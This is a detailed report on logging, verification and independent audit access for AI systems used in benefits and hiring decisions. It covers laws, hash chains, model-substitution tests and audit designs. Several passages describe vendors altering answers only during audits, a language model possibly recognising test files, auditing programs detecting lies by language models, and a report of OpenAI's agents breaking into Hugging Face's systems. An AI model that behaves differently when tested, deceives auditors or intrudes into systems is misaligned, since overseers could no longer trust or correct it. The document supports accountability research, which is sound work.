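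A person refused food or housing assistance may do better under the Act, which lists public benefits among the decisions it covers. But the Act defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado" and does not make clear whether that includes a state agency.

The Act also exempts a tool used "solely to summarize" or organise information for human review. A related exemption applies only if the tool produces no recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the decision. An agency that used a model like the one in Whitlock's case would rely on these exemptions. An applicant could argue, as under the EU's similar exemption, that the summary itself contains a judgment about her needs. Job applicants are in the strongest position, because a hiring score is clearly more than a summary and the health exemption does not cover hiring.

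### The repealed act, the lawsuit and the unfinished rules

The new Act replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new Act omits the earlier law's requirements for risk-management programs, impact assessments and reasonable care to avoid discrimination. The earlier law would generally have required deployers to assess each high-risk system every year, including for the risk of discrimination, and to keep the assessments for at least three years.

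Those assessments would have provided evidence about groups of people, and the new Act does not require anyone to create such evidence. Only the Attorney General could have enforced the old law, as with the new Act, so challengers would have had to seek the assessments in discovery. Companies would have found it harder to claim the privilege that protected Workday's bias tests, because the law required the assessments.

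The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026. The Attorney General confirmed that he would not enforce that law over the summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the lawsuit could also delay the new Act. Mills reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) that the case was still going and enforcement was suspended in early October. Since the legislature has repealed the duties that xAI challenged, the company would now have to show how the new ones harm it.

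The Attorney General must adopt the rules on explanations, correction and human review by January 1, 2027. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups complained at the October 26 hearing about the short time to prepare. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. The Attorney General's office has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. No final rules seem to have appeared by early December. The Act sets a start date of January 1 whether or not the rules are finished, although Davis Polk describes the date as depending on them.

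### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor how it operates. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public place. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. For a system that scores job or benefit applicants, the vendor decides which events are relevant, although technical standards may narrow the choice.

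Article 19 requires vendors to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 imposes the same duty on deployers. The vendor therefore normally has to keep the logs when the system runs on its servers, and the agency does when it runs the system itself. This avoids the gap in the Workday case, where each side pointed to the other, but the agency may still be unable to get a copy of the vendor's logs if its contract does not provide for one.

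National authorities can demand the logs from a vendor if they give reasons. The person refused has no such right under the AI Act and would have to use the GDPR to request the personal data in the logs. In 2023, in a case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the CJEU held that a customer could learn when and why the bank's staff had looked at his data, but could learn their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively and the staff's rights had been taken into account. Someone in Whitlock's position in Europe could use this ruling to ask when her caseworker opened the file.

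Six months is a short time to keep a log that someone may need to dispute a refusal. CK's case took more than five years to get from the first Austrian ruling in her favour to the CJEU. A prompt request to preserve the log would usually solve this, but many people find a lawyer only after the first appeal fails.

The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties too, until December 2027 for the listed uses. The transitional rules in the Act as adopted in 2024 also exempt systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that persuaded regulators its summarising tool did only preparatory work would have no logging duty.

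California's civil-rights regulations have included a more useful rule since October 1, 2025. They require employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, including the system's inputs and outputs and any data used to customise it for them. A rejected applicant could therefore seek her score from the employer even if the vendor refused to hand it over.

### What a useful log would contain

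The table shows an invented log entry for the summary that led to Whitlock's cut in hours. The last three columns show what each law would require if it covered her case. Colorado's exemptions would probably exclude her case, and California's rule applies only to employment.

| Field | Invented entry | Colorado | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run and time | Run 48,213, March 2, 2027, 14:02:11 | Not named | Biometric systems only | Not named |
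| System prompt | "Summarise this file on one page for a home-care assessment. Stress what the client can still do." | Not named | Unspecified | Arguably, as customisation data |
| Retrieved documents | 62 of the file's 140 pages, including the 2023 care note (page 31) and a nurse's record of two falls (page 118) | Types and sources; draft rules add the inputs | Matched inputs in biometric systems only | Yes |
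| Model version | CareSummary 3.2, with a fingerprint of the weights | Version number, yes | Unspecified | Not named |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 1846 | Not named | Unspecified | Not named |
| Output | Full text, including "Her sister provides evening care. She moves around the home with little help." | Final inferences, under the draft rules | Unspecified | Yes |
| Reviewer's edits | Caseworker 212 corrected the spelling of one medicine | Draft rules, for a later review only | Reviewer's identity, biometric systems only | Not named |
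| Reviewer's time | Opened the summary at 14:06:10 and approved the ratings at 14:07:00; did not open the file | Draft rules, for a later review only | Unspecified | Not named |

The system prompt is the instruction that the vendor or agency gives the model for every file. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, and the seed is the number that starts the random draws. The retrieved documents are the parts of a file that the software selects and passes to the model.

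The last of these would show Whitlock where the mistake happened. Page 118 is on the list, so the model received the record of the falls and left it out of the summary. If page 118 had been missing, the fault would have been in the software that selects the pages, and testing the model alone would not have revealed it. The corrected spelling suggests that the caseworker read the summary, but the last row shows that she did not compare it with the file that day.

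None of the three laws mentions the sampling settings, and only California's might cover the prompt. An agency could comply with all three and still leave an expert unable to rerun the same request. An agency could also easily log the model's name without its settings, because the vendor's software may hide the settings from it.

### How to show that nobody changed the log

A vendor could rewrite an entry after Whitlock complained, for example by changing 50 seconds to 600. The usual defence is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint is computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint.

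In a toy version, each entry's fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 31, adding the number of seconds the reviewer spent, and keeping the last three digits. The starting value is 0, so Whitlock's entry gives 0 × 31 + 50, or 050. The next case took 340 seconds, which gives 50 × 31 + 340 = 1,890, so its fingerprint is 890. The third took 95 seconds, which gives 890 × 31 + 95 = 27,685, or 685.

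| Entry | Reviewer's time in seconds | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 1 became 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Whitlock) | 50 | 050 | 600 |
| 2 | 340 | 890 | 940 |
| 3 | 95 | 685 | 235 |

If the vendor changes only the 50, anyone who recalculates the first fingerprint gets 600, which does not match the stored 050. If the vendor replaces that fingerprint too, the second one no longer matches. But the vendor owns the log and can recalculate all three fingerprints, and the new chain would then look consistent.

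The vendor must therefore give the latest fingerprint to somebody it doesn't control before any dispute begins. Every evening, it could send the latest fingerprint, 685 in this example, to the state auditor or publish it in an official bulletin. This is a commitment, because the vendor can't later produce a different log with the same final fingerprint. The toy version doesn't guarantee this, since changing 50 to 1,050 leaves every fingerprint the same, but SHA-256 has far too many possible fingerprints for anyone to find such a match. The auditor does not need to see any applicant's data.

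An even simpler commitment would be to print the entry's fingerprint in the refusal letter. Whitlock would not need to understand it, but if she later obtained the log, her expert could calculate the fingerprint and compare it with the one in the letter. This would also have addressed the worry about draft Rule 901(c), that a challenger who suspects a fabricated log has to find the evidence in the vendor's files.

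A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the vendor wrote it, and it doesn't reveal changes made before the commitment or runs the vendor never logged. To expose unlogged runs, the agency could refuse to issue any decision without an entry number, so that a missing run would leave a gap in the sequence.

### Why the same request can produce a different answer

Even if the log is complete and unaltered, a rerun can give a different summary through chance or a change of model, as with Fox's ChatGPT prompt. Recording the seed and archiving a copy of the model would address both causes.

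A language model's answers can vary even with the randomness switched off, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model does billions of additions for each word. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and it then generates every later word from different text.

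For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". They found that the main cause was how busy the server was. The server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a group affects the order in which numbers are added.

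Rewriting the calculations so that the group size made no difference produced 1,000 identical answers. In a test on a smaller model, the best version took about 60 per cent longer than the standard software. A vendor could accept that delay for decisions about benefits, which are a small share of what most AI companies process. Without such a fix, a rerun that differs from the logged summary does not show that the vendor falsified the log.

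### Checking which model the vendor ran

The log lists CareSummary 3.2, but the vendor could have used a cheaper model or a compressed copy of the right one. Compression, or quantisation, stores the weights with fewer digits, which saves money but sometimes makes the model less accurate. If the vendor rents the model from another company, it might not know about a change.

One way to check which model a service is running is to compare many of its answers with answers from the model it claims to use. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compared answers from commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models with answers generated from the weights Meta had published, and tested statistically whether both sets came from the same model. In 11 of 31 cases, the test indicated that they did not. A difference may have an innocent cause, such as an added safety filter or different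 software, but the service's customers would not necessarily know about it.

The model named in a log may not be the one that ran, and this risk can be greater when access is bought through a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 study, identified 17 unofficial services that resold access to well-known models and found that researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. The study tested three of the services in detail, and they failed about 46 per cent of the tests meant to confirm which model was answering. Agencies usually buy through official channels, so this figure does not describe them.

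These comparisons show what a service supplies on the day of the test, but Whitlock needs to know what it ran on March 2. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) also found that tests using only the text of the answers have difficulty detecting subtle changes, such as a compressed model or a substitute used for only some requests.

*DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, November 2025) describes a way to check a single logged answer. The checker gives her own copy of the model the logged prompt and seed, then finds which token it would have chosen at each point in the answer, given the logged text up to that point. Because she always continues from the logged text, a rounding difference at one token does not affect the rest of the comparison. The model's choices match the logged tokens almost everywhere if the vendor was honest, and less often if it used another model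 or a compressed one.

In their experiments, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly, so Whitlock's one-page summary would be long enough. But the method needs a trusted copy of the weights and the seed, which none of the three laws mentions. If the model is proprietary, only the vendor or someone it gives access to could do the check.

Cai and colleagues discuss secure hardware as an alternative. Such a processor can sign a statement identifying the software and weights it loaded, and the vendor could store the signature with each log entry. An expert could then check the model without seeing the weights, if she trusted the processor's manufacturer and had a fingerprint of the correct model for comparison.

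### Cost and privacy

Storing these records would cost little. A 140-page file contains roughly 420,000 characters, or 0.42 megabytes as plain text. An agency that made 100,000 decisions a year would accumulate about 126 gigabytes over three years, which would cost about $3 a month to store at a typical cloud price of about 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month. Scanned pages of 100 kilobytes each would take up 4.2 terabytes and cost about $100 a month.

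Staff time costs far more. If reviewers spent five minutes explaining each decision in writing, 100,000 decisions a year would take more than 8,300 hours, the work of about five people. If they explained only refusals and cuts, and those made up one decision in five, one person could do the work. The agency would also have to pay somebody to find, check and redact records that people requested.

The privacy risks are more troubling, because a log that copies every medical file creates a second place from which the files can leak. The agency can reduce this risk by storing each file once, under its normal protections, and putting only the page numbers and a fingerprint in the log. But a fingerprint can give away a short entry. If someone knows that an entry contains only a number of hours per week, they can calculate the fingerprint of every number up to 168 and see which one matches. The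 agency can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before calculating the fingerprint. When the retention period ends, it can delete the entry and the random number but keep the fingerprint, so the rest of the chain still works.

Recording how long a caseworker spends on each file also monitors the caseworker. A manager could use the times to push staff to work faster, and staff who knew that judges might read them could leave files open to make their reviews look longer. Allowing access to the times only for appeals, audits and lawsuits would reduce the first problem. To reduce the second, the log could also record which pages the caseworker opened, though that would mean even closer monitoring.

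Deployers also have a reason not to keep good logs voluntarily, because the logs can help applicants. The agency in Whitlock's case would probably prefer to have no entry showing a 50-second review. Colorado's proposed presumption is the most promising solution, because the agency would need a detailed record to show that its caseworker had reached her own conclusion.

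## Proposals for independent audit access

Even a complete log records only one run. To find out how often a system makes the same mistake, or whether it treats men and women differently, somebody has to test it on many cases. Few challengers can do this, because the vendor controls the system. Several proposals would let an independent auditor run the tests and report the results without revealing the vendor's secrets.

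### What each level of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case that auditors need more than black-box access. The table applies the paper's levels of access to the language model that summarised Whitlock's file.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs she chooses | How often summaries leave out falls, and whether changing the client's sex changes the rate |
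| Output probabilities | How likely the model was to choose each word | Whether it came close to mentioning the falls |
| White-box | The weights and internal computation, and the chance to retrain a copy | Whether the model registers the client's sex internally, and which unusual files make it fail |
| Documents and staff | Prompts, training data, internal tests and conversations with developers | Whether the vendor knew about the omissions, and why it told the model to stress what clients can still do |

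Output probabilities can save an auditor many queries. Suppose the model gave a 55 per cent chance to the full stop it chose and 45 per cent to a word that would have introduced the falls. The auditor can see from one run that the model was almost as likely to mention the falls at that point as to omit them. Without the probabilities, establishing this would take dozens of runs.

Casper and colleagues' main argument for white-box access is that queries can reveal a fault but cannot rule one out, however many the auditor runs, unless she makes further assumptions. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate which small change to an input would push the model furthest towards a failure, so she can search for failures instead of guessing where they are.

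One example is a model that panders to its users' politics. Queries can only produce examples in which it did or didn't pander. If a second program can't predict from the model's internal state whether the user is conservative or liberal, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. She could check in the same way whether the internal state reveals a client's sex, though the second program might be too weak to detect it.

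Cen and Alur (2024) viewed black-box access more favorably in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They called it the minimum for an informative audit, and argued that it exposes vendors to less risk and suits AI well because auditors can easily query a system repeatedly. They did not settle when an auditor needs more access.

Cen returned to that question two years later in Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, which trained programs to act as auditors and varied the resources each one received. In one experiment, the programs estimated how differently 1,650 small models treated two groups. More queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the auditing program was large enough to use them, while seeing inside the models reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because a gap between groups is measured from the models'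 outputs. The models had only five inputs each, so the exact figures won't carry over to a commercial system, but the reasoning should.

White-box access helped more when the task was to detect lies by four large language models. With 3,000 example conversations and no access to the models' internal layers, the auditing program scored an average of 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 100 examples and one layer of the model's internal state, it scored 0.92. But on kinds of lie absent from its training data, the average fell to 0.67 even with full access. Internal evidence is therefore least dependable for faults that nobody has anticipated, which is where Casper and colleagues most hoped it would help.

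A challenger who suspects discrimination should ask for more test runs before asking for the weights. Documents are often more useful than either for arguing that a deployer misused a system, because neither the weights nor the outputs show what the vendor told the agency.

### How many cases a query audit needs

An auditor can report a gap that doesn't exist or miss one that does, so she limits both risks in advance. She usually accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a gap when there is none, and aims for an 80 per cent chance, called the power, of detecting a gap of a given size.

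Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. The number of cases she needs in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The 0.37 measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps take many more cases to detect. She would need about 6,500 cases per group to detect a difference between 22 per cent and 20 per cent.

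A small audit can miss bias. With 100 cases in each group, an auditor would detect a gap between rates of 30 and 20 per cent only about 38 per cent of the time. A vendor that publishes a clean result from 200 cases may therefore still have a biased tool.

She can do better with Rickman's method of submitting each case twice and changing only the person's sex. Suppose the tool recommends only the man in 12 per cent of pairs and only the woman in 2 per cent. The gap is still ten points, but just over 100 pairs are enough to detect it, because giving both versions identical qualifications removes most of the chance variation. This tests only whether the tool reacts to sex itself, so it would miss a tool that marks down career breaks, which are more common among women.

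### Vendors that behave well only when audited

Cen and Alur wrote that black-box results are bound to match how a system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

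A vendor can cheat in a fairness audit by changing very few answers. In the hiring example, the auditor submits 290 men and 290 women, and the tool recommends 87 men and 58 women, a ratio of 0.67. If the vendor turns 12 of the women's rejections into recommendations, the ratio rises to 0.80 and the tool passes the four-fifths rule. The vendor has changed only about 2 per cent of the answers, and the tool still treats real applicants as it did before.

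The auditor can catch altered answers by including cases whose true answer she already knows. If the vendor can't recognise them, ten such cases have about a 19 per cent chance of including at least one altered answer, and 50 have about a 65 per cent chance. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) that the auditor must keep her reference cases private, because a vendor that knows them can always find a set of answers that looks both fair and honest.

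People who have contested decisions could supply auditors with test cases. An applicant's rejection letter records what the tool did when nobody was auditing it, so an auditor could resubmit the same application and see whether the answer changes. This works well if the tool uses a fixed formula. A language model's answer can change by chance, so the auditor would have to compare rejection rates across many cases.

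Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the questions as well. The vendor must first answer a much larger set of cases and lock in its answers. The auditor then retrieves the few she wants with an encrypted request that hides her choices from the vendor. She learns nothing about the other answers. A dishonest vendor has to alter answers throughout the larger set, which makes it more likely to alter one she can check.

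The method was tested on a model trained on criminal-justice records, with an audit of 1,389 cases drawn from 2,778. To hide half of the racial gap, the vendor had to change 156 answers instead of 39. With 50 known cases, the chance of catching these changes rose from 68 to 90 per cent. Where the smaller group made up 8 per cent of the cases and the gap was tiny, the chance was still below 3 per cent. The method takes little time, with each retrieval lasting between a millisecond and four seconds depending on the size of the database.

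Deeper access also helps auditors detect false answers. In another of Goyal and colleagues' experiments, the vendor secretly reported the answer to a different question from the one the auditor asked. An auditor who saw only yes or no did no better than chance, however many queries she made. Access to the raw score and the internal layers raised the result to about 0.69 on average. That is still too weak to support an accusation of fraud, though the false answers were chosen to be hard to spot.

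When challengers pool their tests, a vendor could join the group under another name. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) shows that a single participant who sends invented results can make a language model look fair. Each false report looks like an honest one from somebody with unusual test cases. The false reports become detectable over time because the dishonest participant has to keep adjusting them to cancel out everyone else's, while an honest participant's results stay consistent.

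The easiest safeguard is not to tell the vendor about the audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulators usually have to announce theirs, which gives a vendor time to prepare. Whitlock's agency would not have to, and it could mix invented files into its normal workload so that the vendor would have no reason to treat them differently. Goyal and colleagues warn that a language model may still recognise a test on its own, so the invented files would have to look like real ones.

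### A neutral expert appointed by the court

Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a US federal judge can appoint an expert who works for neither side. The expert must tell both sides what she finds, and either can question her under oath. In most civil cases the parties pay her fee in shares the judge sets, and in criminal cases the fee comes from public funds. Whitlock could therefore use every finding, and the judge could order the agency to pay all or most of the fee.

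The court-ordered review of New Jersey's Alcotest breathalyser, which found significant errors, is an encouraging precedent. But judges rarely appoint experts, partly because they expect the parties to supply their own. Appointing an expert also doesn't bind a vendor outside the lawsuit, so the judge would need to issue a subpoena as well. And an expert can examine only what is relevant to the claims, so a neutral expert would not have got the Lokken families the nH Predict source code.

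Medicaid hearings already have a similar arrangement for medical assessments. If a hearing officer thinks an independent one is necessary, federal rules require the agency to pay for it and put it in the record. Extending that rule to independent tests of the software would be the simplest reform for someone in Whitlock's position, because she would not have to file a lawsuit first.

### A secure room or a computing enclave

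Under a secure-room arrangement, the auditor works on the vendor's premises or on a machine the vendor has prepared, and takes away only her findings. Casper and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities. They also describe a remote version, in which the auditor writes her tests on a mock model and the vendor runs them on the real one. This is convenient, but it again gives the vendor a chance to change the answers.

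An enclave is a sealed part of a computer's processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. The vendor loads its encrypted weights, the auditor loads the test files, and both approve the program that will run the tests. The processor signs a record of what it ran and releases only the agreed result, for instance "falls omitted in 31 per cent of files". The vendor never sees the test files, so it can't prepare for them, and the auditor never sees the weights.

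Both sides have to trust the processor's manufacturer. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the enclaves in Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. A dishonest vendor would have that access to a server in its own building, so a court or university should house the server.

Whitlock could use only the findings that can be released under the agreement. If it allows only one summary statistic, she learns how often the model omits falls but gets no examples to show a hearing officer. Who pays is not settled, and a vendor that provides the room will usually want the auditor to cover its costs.

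### A zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The simplest case is a formula that adds up points. Suppose it multiplies Whitlock's bathing rating of 2 by 6 and her walking rating of 1 by 3, for a total of 15. The vendor wants to keep the 6 and the 3 secret.

The agency raises 5 to the power of each weight, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder. For the 6, 5⁶ = 15,625, which leaves 8. For the 3, 5³ = 125, which leaves 10. Whitlock raises each published number to the power of her corresponding rating and multiplies the results. She gets 8² × 10¹ = 640, which leaves 19 when divided by 23. The agency told her that her total was 15, and 5¹⁵ also leaves 19, so the two match. If the agency had told her 14, she would have got 13 and known that the total was wrong.

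Anyone could find the weights by trial and error when the number is as small as 23. Real systems work on the same principle but use enormous numbers and mix in random ones.

Such a proof would meet the Houston judge's narrow definition of accuracy, since it shows that the vendor applied its own formula to the right ratings. It would not show whether the formula measures need. A vendor could also prove that its model passed a fairness test on an agreed set of cases. Godinot and colleagues list methods that do this for decision trees, a type of small model, and for decisions made while a system is in use. They note that these methods require the vendor's cooperation and can take a lot of computing.

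For a points formula, the proof takes negligible computation. A neural network performs billions of multiplications, and the proof has to cover all of them. In 2024 a system called zkLLM proved a complete run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Running such a model without a proof takes seconds. At zkLLM's speed, proving the 580 answers in the hiring audit would take one machine about six days, which is feasible. Methods have probably improved since, but the largest commercial models are many times bigger, and Whitlock's 140-page file is far longer than a job application. For now, proofs are practical for formulas and small models, but doubtful for a language model reading a file that long.

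The greatest advantage of these proofs is that they can tie an audit to an individual decision. If the vendor committed to one model, and the audit report and Whitlock's letter both referred to that commitment, she could show that the model that failed the audit had also summarised her file. Anyone can check a proof, and the vendor pays to produce it.

### A regulator's power to inspect

A regulator can demand material before anyone sues and can look at all of a vendor's customers at once. Under Article 74 of the EU's AI Act, authorities can obtain the source code of a high-risk system if they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. The public pays for this oversight, and the regulator's ability to visit repeatedly makes cheating harder.

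The affected person usually benefits least from this design. She can complain to the authority, but the Act gives her no right to see what the inspectors found, and the inspectors must protect the vendor's secrets. Unless the authority publishes a decision, she may not learn that it agreed with her.

| Design | May Whitlock use the findings? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Court's expert | Yes, and she can question the expert | The parties, in shares the judge sets |
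| Secure room or enclave | Only those the terms let out | Whatever the terms provide |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, she or her expert can check it | The vendor |
| Regulator's inspection | Only if the regulator publishes them or a court orders it | The public |

### Vendors' objections

Vendors say that auditors could copy their systems. Goyal and colleagues accept that even ordinary query access has let people infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data and train imitations of it. But the risk depends on the system. If a formula has 20 weights and a starting sum and returns an exact score, 21 well-chosen queries reveal all of it, while 580 summaries reveal very little about a language model. The objection is therefore strongest for simple formulas. But public bodies often use these to apply public rules, as with BOSCO, and that is where secrecy is hardest to justify.

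In response to security concerns, Casper and colleagues say that financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality contracts and independence rules. They add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there will "always be better methods" of checking performance than reading source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Goyal and colleagues' results support it for measuring gaps between groups but contradict it for detecting dishonest answers.

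The cost objection is weaker than it sounds. Whitlock's file is about 105,000 tokens, so 580 files of that length would total 61 million. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, the runs would cost less than $200. Someone would then have to compare the summaries with the files. If the falls were already marked, this might take five minutes per file, or 48 hours in all. By comparison, the care that Whitlock lost is worth about $26,500 a year at an assumed $30 an hour, and the results would also serve every other client.

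### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to Wright and colleagues (2024) in *Null Compliance*. The city has enforced it since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test the tools every year. They must also post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates about the tools.

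The audit reports an impact ratio, which compares selection rates as the four-fifths rule does. It covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so it would not have helped with most of the Workday plaintiffs' case. There is no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and go on using the tool.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for the published results of the bias audits that New York City requires for automated hiring tools. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits, covering about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant-tracking software. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers overwrote last year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The low count doesn't prove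 that employers broke the law, because the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

Many audits also lacked data on the sex or race of a large number of applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.84. Another 40 applicants don't state their sex, and 10 of them advance. If all 40 are women, the women's rate falls to 52 out of 140, or 37 per cent, and the ratio to 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule in this way. For tools that give scores, the audits count how many people in each group score above the median, which reveals little about an employer that interviews only the top 5 per cent.

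The state's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. Both work for a consultancy that sells bias audits, so they gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with the law firm's.

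The city accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full. Citing limited resources, it refused to look for violations without a complaint or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. This is a poor result for the inspection model, because the department had the power to interview staff and demand demonstrations but hardly used it. Relying on complaints also works poorly when applicants seldom know that a tool rejected them.

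The law preserves an applicant's right to sue, and she may cite a published audit summary in a discrimination claim. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and the summary often combines data from many employers. DLA Piper advises companies to have lawyers review their existing audits under privilege, so the more candid version of an audit could end up as secret as Workday's tests.

### Researchers' access to platform data in the EU

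The EU has tried giving access to researchers instead of auditors. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, such as TikTok and Google Search. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which vets the application and passes the request to the platform. According to a European Commission guide (2025), researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and study "systemic risks". The platform provides the data through an online connection or a secure processing environment, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a page by the Croatian regulator HAKOM.

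The scheme opened in October 2025. By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests but had obtained no data, Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. The Commission met the platforms that month to help get the first requests started. Ireland's regulator is responsible for 15 of the 25 designated platforms, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), so any delay there affects most of the platforms. Platforms can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken their security.

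Researchers must publish their results free of charge, so an affected person can read and cite them, but she can't request a study of her own case. The Act also doesn't cover benefits or hiring software. Researchers must find their own funding, and the platform must prepare the data. The independence rules are stricter than New York's, where the auditor's income depends on the employer. But seven months without access suggests that a careful vetting process would be too slow for Whitlock, whose hearing is weeks or months away.

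### Audits of leading AI developers

The companies that build the largest models have received most of the attention in 2026, mainly because of accidents and misuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes graded levels of assurance for them and examines alternatives to having the audited company pay for the audit. A bill in the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would require some audits. These proposals don't address individual decisions, but the terms these companies accept may influence what smaller vendors accept.

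The terms of access have been narrow so far. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers from the evaluation group METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions in advance, that the researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

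In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the companies. More than 100 researchers and other experts responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's most trusted staff, including private conversations with employees. They also want evaluators to control their own reports, companies to have a limited time to request cuts, and no payment to depend on the findings.

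In private, however, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), which relied on two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

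Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms, Stan (2026) writes in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. OpenAI said that it removes secret details and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts. That is a useful minimum, because readers then know that something is missing. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture, and said when it announced the arrangement that such evaluations should not work this way, according to the outlet that published Stan's report.

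Even under the letter's proposal, Whitlock would benefit only indirectly. Evaluators would not have access to sensitive data belonging to a company's customers, which would include her file and probably the agency's logs. But if they published a finding that the model often drops important facts from long documents, her lawyer could cite it to justify testing the vendor's summaries.
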